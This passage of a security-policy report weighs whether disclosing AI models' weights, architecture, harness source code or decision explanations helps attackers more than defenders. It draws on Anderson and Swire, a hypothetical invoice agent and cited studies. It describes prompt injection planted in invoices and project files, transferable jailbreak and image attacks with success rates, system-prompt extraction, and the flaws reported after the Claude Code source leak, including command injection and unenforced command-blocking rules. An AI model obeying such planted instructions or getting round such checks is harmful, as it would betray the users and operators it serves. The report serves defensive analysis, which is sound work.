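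The most troubling departure is a system with a huge number of rare flaws. Anderson imagines a million flaws, each of which a tester would hit once in a billion hours. An attacker who needs only one will find it after about 1,000 hours. A defender who tests for a million hours will find about 1,000 flaws, so he has about a 0.1% chance of having removed the one the attacker finds. *K*/*t* no longer holds, since testing barely lowers the rate at all. Only *a* matters, because making defenders' search five times as effective would remove about 5,000 flaws, with almost no effect, whereas the same improvement for attackers would cut their wait to 200 hours. The security researcher Eric Rescorla concluded that publishing and fixing such flaws might do net harm, because the repair makes systems hardly any safer and any system without it becomes trivial to attack.

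### Swire's conditions

Swire (2001), in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, came at the same problem from law and economics. Peter Swire had worked on encryption and computer security policy in the Clinton White House. His standard example of a hidden defence is a pit covered with leaves, which may catch the first trespasser on the path. It is much less use against someone who survived it last week, or whose friends have posted its location on the internet. How well hiding works depends, in his model, on three things:

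- whether attackers try once or repeatedly
- how much they learn from each attempt
- how easily they can pass on what they learn

Firewalls, encryption and mass-market software all do badly on these criteria, because attacks on them take little effort, happen often and are easy to describe to others. US military computers were already being attacked more than 10,000 times a month. Swire adds that public attacks give the maker a reason to repair the product quickly, so over time openness can improve the defence as well as expose it.

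The invoice agent resembles the firewall more than the pit, because a supplier can send many bills and see whether the firm pays each one at once or holds it for the clerk. If he knows only that the limit is below €10,000, he can halve the remaining range with each bill and find the limit to within about €10 after ten bills. Keeping the figure out of the manual only delays him.

A defender can recover some of the advantage it had against a first attack by changing its hidden defences. The firm could announce that its clerk phones the supplier about one bill in ten, chosen at random, and keep only the day's selection secret. A fraudster who knows the whole procedure still can't tell whether the clerk will call about his bill. The selection works like a key, since it is small, secret and new every day. Swire also makes an exception for hidden monitoring, because an attacker who never sees the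 camera can't learn where it is. A firm might reasonably publish its payment rules but not say which patterns in the logs prompt an investigation.

Swire's 2004 article reduces the question to how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises the four resulting cases, and the table adds examples from the invoice agent.

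| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain: the agent reads emailed bills, as every supplier knows | Open source: the code that compares account numbers |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military: one firm's approval limit | Information sharing: a newly found way to get split bills past the limit |

*Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004) calls the model "semi-mathematical" because it ranks the effects as high or low without assigning them numbers. In the notation above, the two effects are *a* and *d*, and whether disclosure helps overall depends on their ratio.

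According to Cybersecurity Wiki, Swire concludes that secrecy suits an organisation that knows who its defenders are and can order them to act, while disclosure suits a product with many independent users whom its maker can't reach privately. This distinction applies well to AI agents. A vendor that runs the agent on its own servers can repair it for every customer overnight and explain the flaw later. If each customer runs a separate copy, the vendor has to tell all of them what to change, and some attackers will hear about it too.

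How fast attackers and defenders learn about a flaw matters as much as how much they learn. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared flaws disclosed fully with flaws disclosed to a limited audience. According to a summary on a London School of Economics (LSE) blog, attacks spread faster after full disclosure but also ended sooner, and the total number of attacks was about the same.

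### Flaws that a developer can't simply patch

All of this concerns ciphers and ordinary programs, but Hall and colleagues think AI developers should learn from it. They want developers to invite outside scrutiny, set up clear channels for reporting flaws, and state which threats a system does not withstand. They don't want every detail published. *The Offense Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, an earlier paper on publishing AI research, is more sceptical of the analogy. It argues that people debating AI publication took their conclusions from software vulnerabilities, where disclosure often favours defence, and that the same can't be assumed elsewhere.

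One reason for doubt is that a flaw in a trained model can't be fixed by correcting a faulty line of code. Hall and colleagues mention Sam Marks's suggestion that AI may therefore resemble biosecurity more than computer security. Biologists who discover how to make a virus more dangerous can't patch the human immune system.

Anderson's formula can show what this changes. Suppose that each discovery of a flaw leads to a lasting repair with probability *f*. His assumption of immediate repair amounts to *f* = 1. With a lower *f*, testing removes flaws more slowly, and attackers find them at the rate

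(*a*/*d*) × *K*/(*ft*).

If *f* is the same for open and closed systems, poor patching hurts both equally. An *f* of one in eight, roughly what the IBM story implies, makes either system eight times as bad. The choice between them still depends on *a*/*d*, so the difficulty of repairing AI isn't in itself an argument for secrecy.

Openness makes a system less secure in two situations. In the first, it brings five times as many reports and the developer can't keep up, so *f* falls only in the open system. With *a* = *d* = 5, a drop in *f* from 1 to 0.4 makes the open system 2.5 times worse than the closed one, instead of equal to it. In the second, *f* is so close to zero that testing removes hardly any of the flaws. The defenders' gain from openness then disappears while the attackers' gain remains, as with Anderson's million rare flaws. Prompt injection might be like this, since there are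 endless ways to word a planted instruction.

The retraining experiments described earlier suggest that models are somewhere in the middle, since training on varied attacks protected them much better than training on many similar ones. The harness is ordinary software, and its flaws can have simple fixes, such as a rule that stops an agent from loading images from unknown addresses. So on this point, the case for disclosure is stronger for the harness than for the model inside it.

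New versions also make earlier testing less useful. Anderson expected newly added code to cause most of a program's failures, and a developer who replaces the model replaces most of what testers have examined. Some of the old testing still counts, because models from one developer tend to share weaknesses, but *t* drops back towards zero for anything that has changed. In one small example, Gemini 2.5 Flash's position bias reversed between its preview and its official release.

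### Weights that nobody can call back

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't retrieve the copies. It can keep testing and retraining its own version, but *t* stops increasing for copies that nobody updates. If the model had 10,000 hours of testing at release and gets another 30,000 afterwards, the rate at which attackers find flaws falls to a quarter in the updated version but stays the same in the old copies. Attackers can also use the old copies as substitutes to develop transfer attacks against the new version.

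Old copies of ordinary programs survive too, so for a firm that wants to stay secure, model weights differ from other software only in degree. The firm can install new weights like any other update. But someone who wants to misuse the model has good reason to keep the old weights. Anderson's formula doesn't cover the harm from such misuse, because it describes attacks on somebody else's system.

A developer also can't undo the publication of a model's weights if it later learns that *a* is larger than *d*, whereas it can open a closed model at any time. This gives some reason to wait when both numbers are uncertain, though waiting may leave serious flaws in place that outside testers would have found. The argument is much weaker for a description of the architecture, because a firm that regrets publishing its approval rules can change them. None of the laws described in the previous section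 requires a developer to publish weights.

A similar problem arose in computer security in the 2000s, when organisations published "anonymised" records, such as the viewing histories of Netflix customers, and researchers showed that they could identify people in them. Nobody could withdraw the data or patch the old anonymisation methods to make them safe. Hall and colleagues argue that publishing the attacks still helped, because organisations became more cautious about releasing such data and researchers developed differential privacy, a mathematical way to measure and limit what a dataset reveals about any one person. Disclosure did not help the people already exposed, but it improved later systems, which in the formula means a lower *K* for those systems rather than a higher *d* for the existing one.

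### No small key to change

Kerckhoffs could let the enemy steal the cipher because its security depended on a secret key. With a strong key, knowing the method barely speeds up the attacker's search, so *a* stays close to 1. An AI agent has some secrets of this kind, such as its bank password, which is short, unrelated to the rest of the design, and replaceable in a minute.

But whether the model obeys a sentence planted in an invoice depends on billions of learned numbers, called weights, rather than on a password. An attacker who has the weights can test wordings on his own computer until one works. Replacing them means retraining the model, which takes far longer than changing a key and may leave the same weakness. So nothing in the design keeps *a* near 1 once the weights are public, and how large it becomes has to be measured by experiment. A firm could try to add a key by marking its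 genuine instructions with a secret code that changes daily. The attacker couldn't forge the code, but the model might still follow an instruction that lacked it.

Controls outside the model don't need a key. In Swire's terms, they are a high, thick wall, which attackers can inspect from a distance without getting over it. One example is the interpreter in CaMeL, which blocks payments to an account taken from an invoice. A fraudster who reads its rules learns which attacks are pointless and perhaps which ones the rules don't cover. That may save him time, so *a* can still exceed 1, but a rule that forbids paying his account will still block the payment.

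### Training data and targets

Hall and colleagues emphasise that an ordinary program is separate from the private data it handles, whereas a model's behaviour comes from its training data, so a tester learns little from a description of the untrained network. A law that requires developers to disclose only the type of network and the number of parameters may therefore leave *d* close to 1. Publishing the training data as well would raise *d* but could expose people's private records, some of which can leak even through partial access to a model.

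The same entanglement complicates reporting flaws. If a researcher finds that a model repeats private records, she might tell the developer, the owner of the data, or the people the records describe, and their interests may conflict. Delay in deciding whom to tell lowers *f*. The trade-off between privacy and performance also lowers *f*, because a developer may hesitate to make a repair that noticeably worsens the product.

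Their most awkward example is the metric, the score that a system is trained or used to maximise. Once people know the score, they can aim at it, and it stops measuring what it was meant to measure. If the invoice agent's vendor published its exact formula for suspicious bills, fraudsters could write bills that score well, which raises *a*. But hiding the formula lowers *d*, because an auditor who can't see it may never notice that it penalises foreign suppliers. Hall and colleagues know of no good parallel in security research. Spam filters and card-fraud scoring seem fairly close. Their operators have long kept the exact thresholds private, while accepting that spammers and thieves will learn some of them by trial and error. For such a score, showing auditors the formula and suppliers only a general description would raise *d* with little effect on *a*.

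## How much does knowing the design help an attacker?

In the formula from the previous section, *a* is the factor by which openness speeds up attackers' search for flaws. Its size depends on what becomes public. A developer that says its model has a defence reveals far less than one that publishes the model's weights. Disclosing the architecture, the harness's source code, or the system's explanations of its decisions falls between these extremes. The evidence is uneven. The best comes from a large experiment on image classifiers and an accidental leak of half a million lines of code.

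### That a defence exists

Suppose the invoice agent's vendor announces that it has trained the tool that reads scanned bills to resist adversarial examples. A fraudster can respond by developing his altered scans on a substitute model that also has a defence, even though he hasn't learned how the vendor's defence works.

*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) measured how much this kind of matching helps. The researchers tested nine published transfer attacks on 181 image-recognition models, 92 ordinary and 89 with some defence against adversarial examples. Each attack altered images to fool a substitute model, and the researchers counted how often other models misread the same images. The alterations were very small. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny images in ten classes, no colour value could change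 by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

The table gives the average rise in the target's error rate, in percentage points.

| Images | Target | Ordinary substitute | Defended substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 71.4 | 19.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Defended | 2.5 | 8.1 |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 33.3 | 7.1 |
| ImageNet | Defended | 1.7 | 4.0 |

The attacker does best in every row when his substitute matches the target in being defended or undefended. Against defended CIFAR-10 models, a defended substitute does more than three times as much damage as an undefended one, even though its defence usually differs from the target's. The study also found that learning the target's status in advance gained the attacker less than half a point on average. This doesn't contradict the first result, which compares matching and mismatched substitutes rather than measuring the benefit of advance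 knowledge.

The researchers used two games to measure how much advance knowledge helps an attacker. In both games, the attacker chooses an ordinary or a defended substitute model and wants the highest possible error rate, while the defender chooses an ordinary or a defended model and wants the lowest. Neither sees the other's choice in the Nash game, but in the Stackelberg game the defender chooses first and the attacker sees that choice. If both play as well as they can, the difference between the error rates in the two games measures how much the disclosure helps the attacker.

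In a longer 2025 version of the paper, Fenaux and colleagues give results for each attack. These are the target's error rates under one of them, VNI-FGSM.

| Attacker's substitute | CIFAR-10, ordinary target | CIFAR-10, defended target | ImageNet, ordinary target | ImageNet, defended target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.55% | 15.68% | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended | 29.82% | 29.47% | 34.84% | 36.41% |

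On CIFAR-10, the defended model makes fewer errors whichever substitute the attacker picks, so a sensible defender will use it. The attacker can work this out and will choose a defended substitute. The error rate is therefore 29.47% both in the game where he knows which model the defender uses and in the game where he has to guess, so an announcement tells him nothing useful. The gap between 2.5 and 8.1 points compares a good choice of substitute with a bad one, whereas the games compare knowing the model with making an intelligent guess, which is usually right.

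On ImageNet, a larger set of more varied pictures, the defender can gain a little by being unpredictable. If the attacker always used a defended substitute, an ordinary model would do slightly better than a defended one, with errors of 34.84% against 36.41%. Let *q* be the chance that the defender uses an ordinary model. The attacker has no reason to prefer either substitute when

58.16*q* + 30.01(1 − *q*) = 34.84*q* + 36.41(1 − *q*).

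This gives a *q* of about 21.5% and an error rate of 36.07%. A defender who must announce a single choice does best with a defended model, but the error rate is then 36.41%, so disclosure raises it by 0.34 percentage points.

Advance knowledge helped five of the nine attacks on CIFAR-10, by an average of 0.46 points, and six on ImageNet, by an average of 0.33. It made no difference to the rest, so the average gain across all nine attacks was about 0.25 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.22 on ImageNet. An attacker who could choose the best of the nine would gain nothing from advance knowledge on CIFAR-10 and 0.18 points on ImageNet.

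Fenaux and colleagues conclude that a developer can benefit from hiding whether it defends its model. This is true in their games, but the benefit is tiny, and some of it has little to do with resistance to attack. With no attack, ordinary ImageNet models misclassify 24.22% of pictures and defended ones misclassify 28.34%. The VNI-FGSM attack, using a defended substitute model, adds 10.62 points to the ordinary models' error rate and only 8.07 to the defended models'. The ordinary models still make fewer errors under this attack because they start out more accurate.

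In the Stackelberg game, a transparent defender must also commit to one model. A defender could instead publish the policy of running an ordinary model at random 21.5% of the time, and hide only which model is running. The attacker would face an error rate of 36.07% whichever substitute he used, so knowing the policy would not help him. This fits Kerckhoffs's principle, since the only secret is small and easy to change.

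The result matters more for testing than for secrecy. Earlier benchmarks used only ordinary substitute models, and the strongest attack in that setup raised the error rate of defended CIFAR-10 models by 4.61 points. With a defended substitute, the strongest attack raised it by 17.19 points. A developer who relied on the earlier benchmarks would have underestimated the damage by a factor of 3.7.

The percentages come from image classifiers and can't be applied to an agent that reads text, but the reasoning carries over better. If nearly every serious vendor filters incoming text for injections, a vendor that says it does so tells attackers little they wouldn't have assumed.

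### The architecture

Under the EU's rules, officials and business customers can learn a general-purpose model's architecture and number of parameters. How much harm it would do if this information spread depends on whether attackers can find it out anyway and whether they need it.

Some of it is hard to hide because of how a language model produces text. In its last step, the model takes a list of *d* internal numbers, **h**, and multiplies it by a large table of weights, **W**, to give every possible next token a score:

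**z** = **Wh**.

The hidden dimension, *d*, is usually a few thousand, while the vocabulary is much larger. The lists of scores can therefore differ in only *d* independent ways, however many prompts someone sends. If *d* were 2, adding multiples of two suitable lists would reproduce every other list. Anyone who can collect complete lists for more than *d* prompts can count the independent ones and learn *d*.

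Researchers showed in 2024 that this worked through commercial interfaces, using a setting that let customers raise or lower a token's score. Most providers have since removed or restricted that setting. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, NightVision, that works without it, using only the probability of the token the model produces. Strange prompts make the next token unpredictable, so repeating each prompt enough times produces a large set of tokens that all the prompts have in common. The method puts the probabilities of those tokens in a table and uses it to estimate roughly how many independent patterns there are. It then estimates the number of layers and parameters from how long the model takes to start answering.

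Ellis and colleagues tested NightVision on 32 open models so that they could check its answers. Its estimate of the hidden dimension was off by 23% on average, though it was exactly right for four models and within 10% for twelve. For models with at least three billion parameters, the estimates of depth and parameter count were off by about 53%, so a model with 100 billion parameters could be reported as having 47 billion or 153 billion. The method needs more than 200 billion tokens for models with billions of parameters, which would cost over $1 million at an illustrative price of $5 per million tokens. The providers' restrictions didn't make extraction impossible, but they made it expensive and imprecise with this method.

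Other facts are much easier to obtain. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of attacks on models offered as online services, describes a tool that identifies which of 42 model versions an application uses, with over 95% accuracy after eight exchanges. It also reports that simple text queries reliably extract system prompts, including from commercial products. Telling the model to keep its prompt secret is a weak defence because it works only if the model follows the instruction. Attackers can also learn about a safety filter from its decisions. *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* (2025) describes copies that could predict the decisions of filters on ChatGPT and two other systems.

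A fraudster targeting the invoice agent would probably gain more from learning which model it runs on, or what its standing instructions say, than from learning how many layers the model has. The model's name and the instructions are also far easier to find out.

An attacker may not need to know the architecture. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) tested altered images on 24 models that accept both pictures and text. The attack, developed on substitute models, succeeded an average of 77.1% of the time against ten leading commercial models and 81.7% against fourteen other widely used ones. Because it worked across so many model families, the paper concludes that it doesn't depend on a close match between the substitute's architecture and the target's. The study didn't compare attackers who knew the target's architecture with attackers who didn't, so knowing it may still give some benefit.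 Still, the number of layers and parameters looks like one of the least useful things a developer could reveal to an attacker.

The architecture of the harness is different, because a diagram showing which check runs before which tool may directly reveal a path that skips the check. The best evidence on this comes from leaked code.

### The source code of a harness

On 31 March 2026, Anthropic released a version of its coding agent, Claude Code, with a file that let anyone reconstruct the original source code, about 512,000 lines in 1,900 files. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company as calling it "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". The leak exposed the harness but not the Claude model's weights or any customer data. Thousands of copies soon appeared online, and Anthropic's takedown notices couldn't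 make the code secret again.

The Claude Code leak was the closest thing to a natural experiment on opening a commercial harness, but it shows only what attackers gain from readable code with the programmers' comments when they already have a compressed version that is hard to read. Users had that version because Claude Code runs on their computers. Attackers would gain more from a leak of a harness that runs only on its vendor's servers.

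Two security companies soon reported flaws. The first report, Adversa AI's *Critical Claude Code vulnerability*, concerns rules that users write to forbid certain commands. When a command was long enough, the harness stopped enforcing those rules and asked the user for permission instead. According to a comment in the leaked code, this was because the programmers had assumed that genuine commands would never be that long. An attacker could get the model to write such a command by planting an instruction in a project file. Adversa AI says Anthropic had already written a version of the check that handled long commands correctly but hadn't turned it on in the public product.

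The second account, Phoenix Security's *Claude Code leak to vulnerability*, describes three places where the harness passed text to the computer's command line without checking it. Phoenix began work on the evening of the leak and reported all three flaws to Anthropic within hours. Its scan of the code found more than 100 possible problems, which it narrowed to eight hypotheses and then to the three confirmed flaws, using AI models for much of the work.

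| Found by | Kind of flaw | Anthropic's response |
|---|---|---|
| Adversa AI | Forbidden-command rules not enforced on very long commands | Apparently fixed in version 2.1.90, by 4 April |
| Phoenix Security | Commands hidden in a setting of the user's system | Closed as "Informative" on 3 April |
| Phoenix Security | Commands hidden in a file's name | No decision reported |
| Phoenix Security | Commands hidden in login settings | Closed as "Informative" on 3 April |

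"Informative" means that Anthropic accepted the reports as information, not as vulnerabilities to fix. It argued that anyone who can change a program's system settings can probably already run code on that computer, and that the login feature worked as designed. This is fairly persuasive for a developer's own machine. Phoenix Security replies that companies also run Claude Code unattended to check code submitted by strangers, and that a submission can include its own settings file. In that mode the agent doesn't ask anyone whether to trust the folder. Anthropic says that whoever sets up the automation takes on that decision. Phoenix, which found the login flaw, scores it at 7.8 out of 10 in ordinary use and 9.9 in unattended systems, so its estimate depends heavily on how much autonomy the agent has.

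The public records don't settle the argument. In *CVE-2026-35022 Detail*, the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) labels the login flaw "Disputed". The flaw's severity score of 9.3 comes from the security company VulnCheck, and the NVD hasn't added its own. *CVE-2026-35020 Detail*, the NVD's entry for the system-setting flaw, had no such label when last modified on 6 April, although Anthropic had rejected that report too. Someone counting "vulnerabilities found after the leak" could reasonably get one, two or four.

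Criminals reacted as quickly as the researchers, but they exploited news of the leak rather than the leaked code. Trend Micro's *Weaponizing Trust Signals* reports that within 24 hours, web pages offering the "leaked" source were distributing malware that steals passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. The operation had been running since February and had impersonated more than 25 software brands before its operators added Claude Code. Trend Micro found 104 repositories with related keywords created in the week after the leak, and confirmed that two of them distributed malware. Neither Trend Micro nor the two companies that found flaws report a criminal attack based on the leaked code, though one might have gone unnoticed or come later.

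### Why the leak can't give a number

Researchers were finding flaws in Claude Code before the March 2026 leak, so flaws found after it were not necessarily found because of it. In *An Evening with Claude (Code)*, Chester (2025) describes a flaw he found one evening in November 2025, while looking for a way to show a client the tool's risks. Phoenix's first findings also took an evening.

On 25 February 2026, about five weeks before the leak, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) published *Caught in the Hook* for the security company Check Point. It described flaws that could make Claude Code run an attacker's commands or send out the user's access key for Anthropic's models when the user opened an untrusted project. ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerabilities in Claude Code Could Enable Remote Code Execution* (2026) lists three flaws, two with a severity of 8.7 and one of 5.3. Anthropic had fixed them all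 before publication, according to TechNadu's *Claude Code Critical Flaws Allowed RCE and API Token Theft*. GitLab's advisory database lists version 2.0.65 as the fix for the flaw that exposed access keys.

The flaws Check Point found resemble those Phoenix found, because in both cases text from a project's settings could become a command. The leak may therefore have helped people find more examples of a known weakness rather than a new kind. Adversa's finding depended more clearly on the source, since the code and its comments showed the limit and the mistaken assumption behind it.

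The period before the leak isn't a clean baseline either. Nolan reports that an early version of Claude Code exposed its source in February 2025, before Anthropic took it down. Some researchers may have kept copies.

The biggest confounder is attention. Suppose ten people examined Claude Code in an ordinary week and found one flaw between them, and 100 people examined it in the week after the leak and found ten. The number of flaws found would rise tenfold, but each person would be no more productive, so *a* would be 1 and the whole increase would come from publicity. To separate the effect of publicity from the effect of knowing the design, a researcher would need to know how many people were looking and for how long, and nobody recorded that.

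The leaked, readable source code helped outsiders find real flaws in a harness within days, so *a* was probably above 1, but we don't know by how much. The effect can't have been overwhelming, or Chester and Check Point would have struggled to find serious flaws without the code. Finding the flaws also led to at least one quick repair, a benefit of openness that *a* doesn't count.

### Agents whose code is already public

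Anthropic leaked Claude Code's source code, but several competitors publish theirs. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) compare the source code of eleven agent harnesses in *Harness Engineering*. They had to use a circulated copy for Claude Code, but OpenAI's Codex CLI, Google's Gemini CLI and most of the others have public code. Codex's public code includes the most elaborate safety layer in the study, with written rules, a second model that reviews requests for approval, and sandboxes for three operating systems.

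If reading the source made a harness very easy to break, the open agents should do much worse in security tests. In the harness tests described earlier, an approval reviewer prevented almost all the harms in Gemini CLI but made little difference in Codex CLI. Both are open, so something other than openness must explain the difference. But these tests don't measure *a*, because the testers used the same kinds of planted instructions on every harness and didn't search each one's code for weaknesses. Counts of published flaws don't help much either, because they depend on how closely people look.

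Secrecy also protects a harness less when competing harnesses resemble it. Barbaste and colleagues found that Codex had adopted Claude Code's terms for hooks, the points where users' own scripts can run, and could import Claude Code's settings. Another open agent reads Claude Code's plugin format. An attacker could study an open harness for ideas on how to attack a closed one, much as attackers use a substitute model in a transfer attack.

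Some of the most serious weaknesses are in the published standards that harnesses share. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, examine the open standard for agent skills. They classify 19 ways to attack or misuse it, and trace the most severe to three features of the design:

- Nothing separates data from instructions.
- A user's single approval lasts indefinitely.
- A skill's statement of what it needs to access has no binding force.

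All of this is visible in the specification, so a vendor that hid its own code would still be exposed.

Li and colleagues contrast skills with ChatGPT Plugins, an earlier system that OpenAI shut down in 2024. A plugin had to declare its operations in a standard format, ran on its maker's servers, and needed OpenAI's approval before publication. Attackers could read a plugin's format as easily as a skill's, but the plugin design restricted them much more. In these two systems, which controls are used seems to matter more than whether attackers can see them.

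### Explanations of decisions

A system can gradually reveal its design by explaining its decisions. The supplier who needed about ten bills to find the invoice agent's approval limit would have needed only one if the agent had told him it held his bill because the amount was above €5,000.

The same thing can happen with a more complicated rule. Suppose the agent calculates a risk score by multiplying each of 20 features of a bill by a weight and adding a constant:

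*s* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₂₀*x*₂₀ + *c*.

A supplier who sees only his scores can work out all 21 unknown numbers from 21 suitably varied bills. If the agent also itemises how much each feature added to the score, he can divide each amount by the feature's value and get every weight from a single bill, as long as none of the features is zero. He can then design a false bill that scores as low as possible. If he saw only whether the agent paid each bill, he would need many more attempts, and some would probably attract attention.

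A neural network is more complex than a simple sum, so an accurate explanation describes its behaviour only for inputs similar to the one explained, and an attacker needs many such explanations to approximate the whole network well. Ordinary code can reveal more than a language model's account of itself, because the messages the code displays are usually true. When Claude Code failed to apply its forbidden-command rules, it displayed a message that the command had too many parts to check individually. An attentive user could have discovered the flaw from that message without seeing the source code.

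A system can still explain its decisions. If the agent wrongly holds back a supplier's bill, the supplier needs to know what to correct. The agent could say that the purchase order number is missing, which would help an honest supplier but be of almost no use to a fraudster.

### The weights

Someone who has a model's weights can do two things that a customer can't. He can calculate how a small change to the input would affect the output, so he knows which changes to try. He can also test attacks on his own computer, where the developer can't see them or close his account.

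The gradient calculation has helped less with text attacks than one might expect. An attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount, as he can the brightness of a pixel, so the calculation is only a rough guide to which word to use. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (2026) describes an attack that doesn't use the calculation and succeeded 90.2% of the time against Llama 2 and 92.7% against Llama 3. When the target had a filter for unnatural text, this attack succeeded 38% of the time against Llama 2, compared with 14% for GCG, a standard white-box attack. Similarly, *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) reports that, against models researchers had specially hardened, attacks prepared elsewhere beat white-box attacks that had optimised their text directly against each target.

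These experiments, which used small or old models, show that the standard white-box methods were poor. Developers who test only with those methods will overestimate how well their models resist attack. The experiments don't show that weights are useless to an attacker. Anyone who has the weights can also run every black-box attack, so having them can't leave an attacker worse off. The tests of eight agent defences described earlier, in which attackers had full knowledge of the system, are a better guide to the worst case.

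Comparisons between open and closed models can mislead in the other direction. *SoK* (2025), a survey with its own experiments, ran the same 16 black-box attacks on both kinds. With no added defence, the attacks succeeded on average 26.5% of the time against closed models and 36.8% against open-weight ones. None of the attacks used the weights, so the gap must come from differences between the models or the safeguards around them, not from the weights being public.

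The chance to practise in private probably matters more than the calculation. In one of the tests described earlier, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 far more often with 100 attempts than with one. Anthropic doesn't publish that model's weights, so attackers have to send all 100 attempts through Anthropic's systems, where the company may notice the pattern and stop them. If they had the weights, they could test the attempts on their own computers and send only one that worked.

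An attacker who doesn't know a model's design can get part of the same advantage by developing attacks on a substitute. *JailBound* (2026) developed jailbreaks on Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, then tried them unchanged on other companies' models. They worked 20.8% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29.5% on GPT-4.1, 36.2% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 41.2% on a small open-weight Llama model. All of these targets are at least a year old, and newer ones may resist better.

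Attacks through images transfer more easily. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) describes altered pictures that lead a model to see content of the attacker's choice. The researchers made these pictures using a local open-weight model, without querying the targets. The attacks succeeded 93% of the time against GPT-5, 81% against Gemini 3.5 Flash and 64% against Claude Sonnet 4.6. A version that could also query the target did better, though there was little room for improvement on GPT-5.

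Attacks succeed much more often when they are allowed to alter the image more visibly. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, the average success rate against six commercial models was 81.4% when each colour value could change by up to 16 steps out of 255, and 47.7% when the limit was 8. A clerk glancing at a scanned bill might overlook even the larger change, particularly if the scan is poor.

If the invoice agent's vendor keeps the weights of its scan-reading model secret, a fraudster can't test his attacks on an exact copy. This secrecy seems to lower his chances considerably when he attacks through text. It may help much less with scanned bills, because the fraudster can prepare his alterations on an open-weight model and send the altered bill once.

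## Does disclosure help defenders, and which form of it works best?

Seeing a system's design helps attackers somewhat, so disclosure improves security only if it helps defenders more. For defenders to benefit, someone qualified has to examine the system, find a flaw and report it. The maker then has to fix the flaw, and customers have to install the fix. If any step fails, the disclosure may help only attackers.

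### From disclosure to repair

The chance that all five steps succeed is the product of the chances at each step. The numbers in the table are invented and cover one flaw in the invoice agent over a year.

| Arrangement | Someone qualified looks | Finds it | Reports it | Vendor fixes it | Customers install the fix | Flaw removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed code, customers update by hand | 60% | 30% | 80% | 50% | 50% | 3.6% |
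| Published code, customers update by hand | 60% | 60% | 80% | 50% | 50% | 7.2% |
| Closed code, vendor updates every copy | 60% | 30% | 80% | 50% | 100% | 7.2% |
| Published code, vendor updates every copy | 60% | 60% | 80% | 50% | 100% | 14.4% |

Publishing the code and automating updates each double the chance of removing the flaw, but only publishing also helps attackers search for it. In the earlier formula, looking and finding determine *d*, the factor by which openness helps defenders, while reporting, fixing and installing determine *f*, the chance that a discovery leads to a lasting repair. A vendor that raises *f* makes its product safer even if it discloses nothing. The main drawback of automatic updates is that customers have to trust the vendor. The publisher of one malicious tool server, for example, used an update to add code that stole data.

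Disclosure often fails to help defenders because nobody examines what was disclosed. *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* cites Bruce Schneier's caveat that open source improves security only if people study the code and developers fix bugs promptly. Thousands of people will read the source code of a famous coding agent, but an invoice agent with 200 customers may attract no readers except a fraudster. Its vendor might gain more by paying one skilled reviewer than by publishing the code.

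Published AI systems are also rarely complete. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases included the "data recipe", the account of the training data that the Open Source Initiative requires in its definition of open-source AI. Researchers can run and attack such a model, but they can't easily trace a suspicious behaviour to the data that caused it.

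The next difficulty is finding the flaw. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined how existing disclosure policies would work for typical flaws in machine learning. Because data shapes a model's behaviour, its flaws are often harder to pinpoint than a programmer's mistake, yet they can be easy to exploit. Reading the invoice agent's code might reveal a missing account check, but not which sentences in an invoice the model will follow as instructions.

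A researcher who finds a flaw needs a safe way to report it. Many companies run bug bounties, which pay for reports, and some offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose. Seven concern monitoring after release, including a bug bounty, a process for reporting flaws and a policy on legal action against good-faith researchers. The developers met an average of 43% of the seven, and Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI met none. OpenAI described its bounty in detail, while Anthropic left out key terms. A company that scored zero might not sue a researcher, but uncertainty about this could be enough to discourage one from reporting a flaw.

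It can also be unclear whether a report describes a flaw at all. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023), which summarises a 2022 workshop of security, AI and legal specialists, notes that wearing sunglasses makes face recognition less reliable but is hardly an attack. If a researcher found that an AI system paid polite invoices faster, it would be similarly unclear whether this was a flaw, and a bounty that covers only coding errors might reject the report. The workshop participants saw no need at that time to change anti-hacking laws for AI, but wanted American agencies to clarify how AI flaws fit their existing rules.

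AI differs most from ordinary software in how hard its flaws are to fix. According to CSET, patches for machine-learning flaws often work only partially, and they can be expensive or reduce the system's performance. Musser and colleagues add that a repair may require retraining the model or may not be feasible, so developers are more likely to leave systems with known flaws online. The group expected more effort to go into limiting the damage than into removing the flaw. Later evidence fits this, since Anthropic's browser safeguards block most attacks, but attackers can still hijack the model when those safeguards are absent.

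Even a good fix may not reach every copy of a model. In 2024, Sidhpurwala and colleagues pointed out that publicly downloadable models lacked established ways to track flaws, repair them, or decide who was responsible for a model over its lifetime. CSET notes that customers often adapt models to their own use, so a flaw may affect one customer's version and not another's. A firm that has fine-tuned the invoice agent on its own bills can't assume that the vendor's test results apply to its copy.

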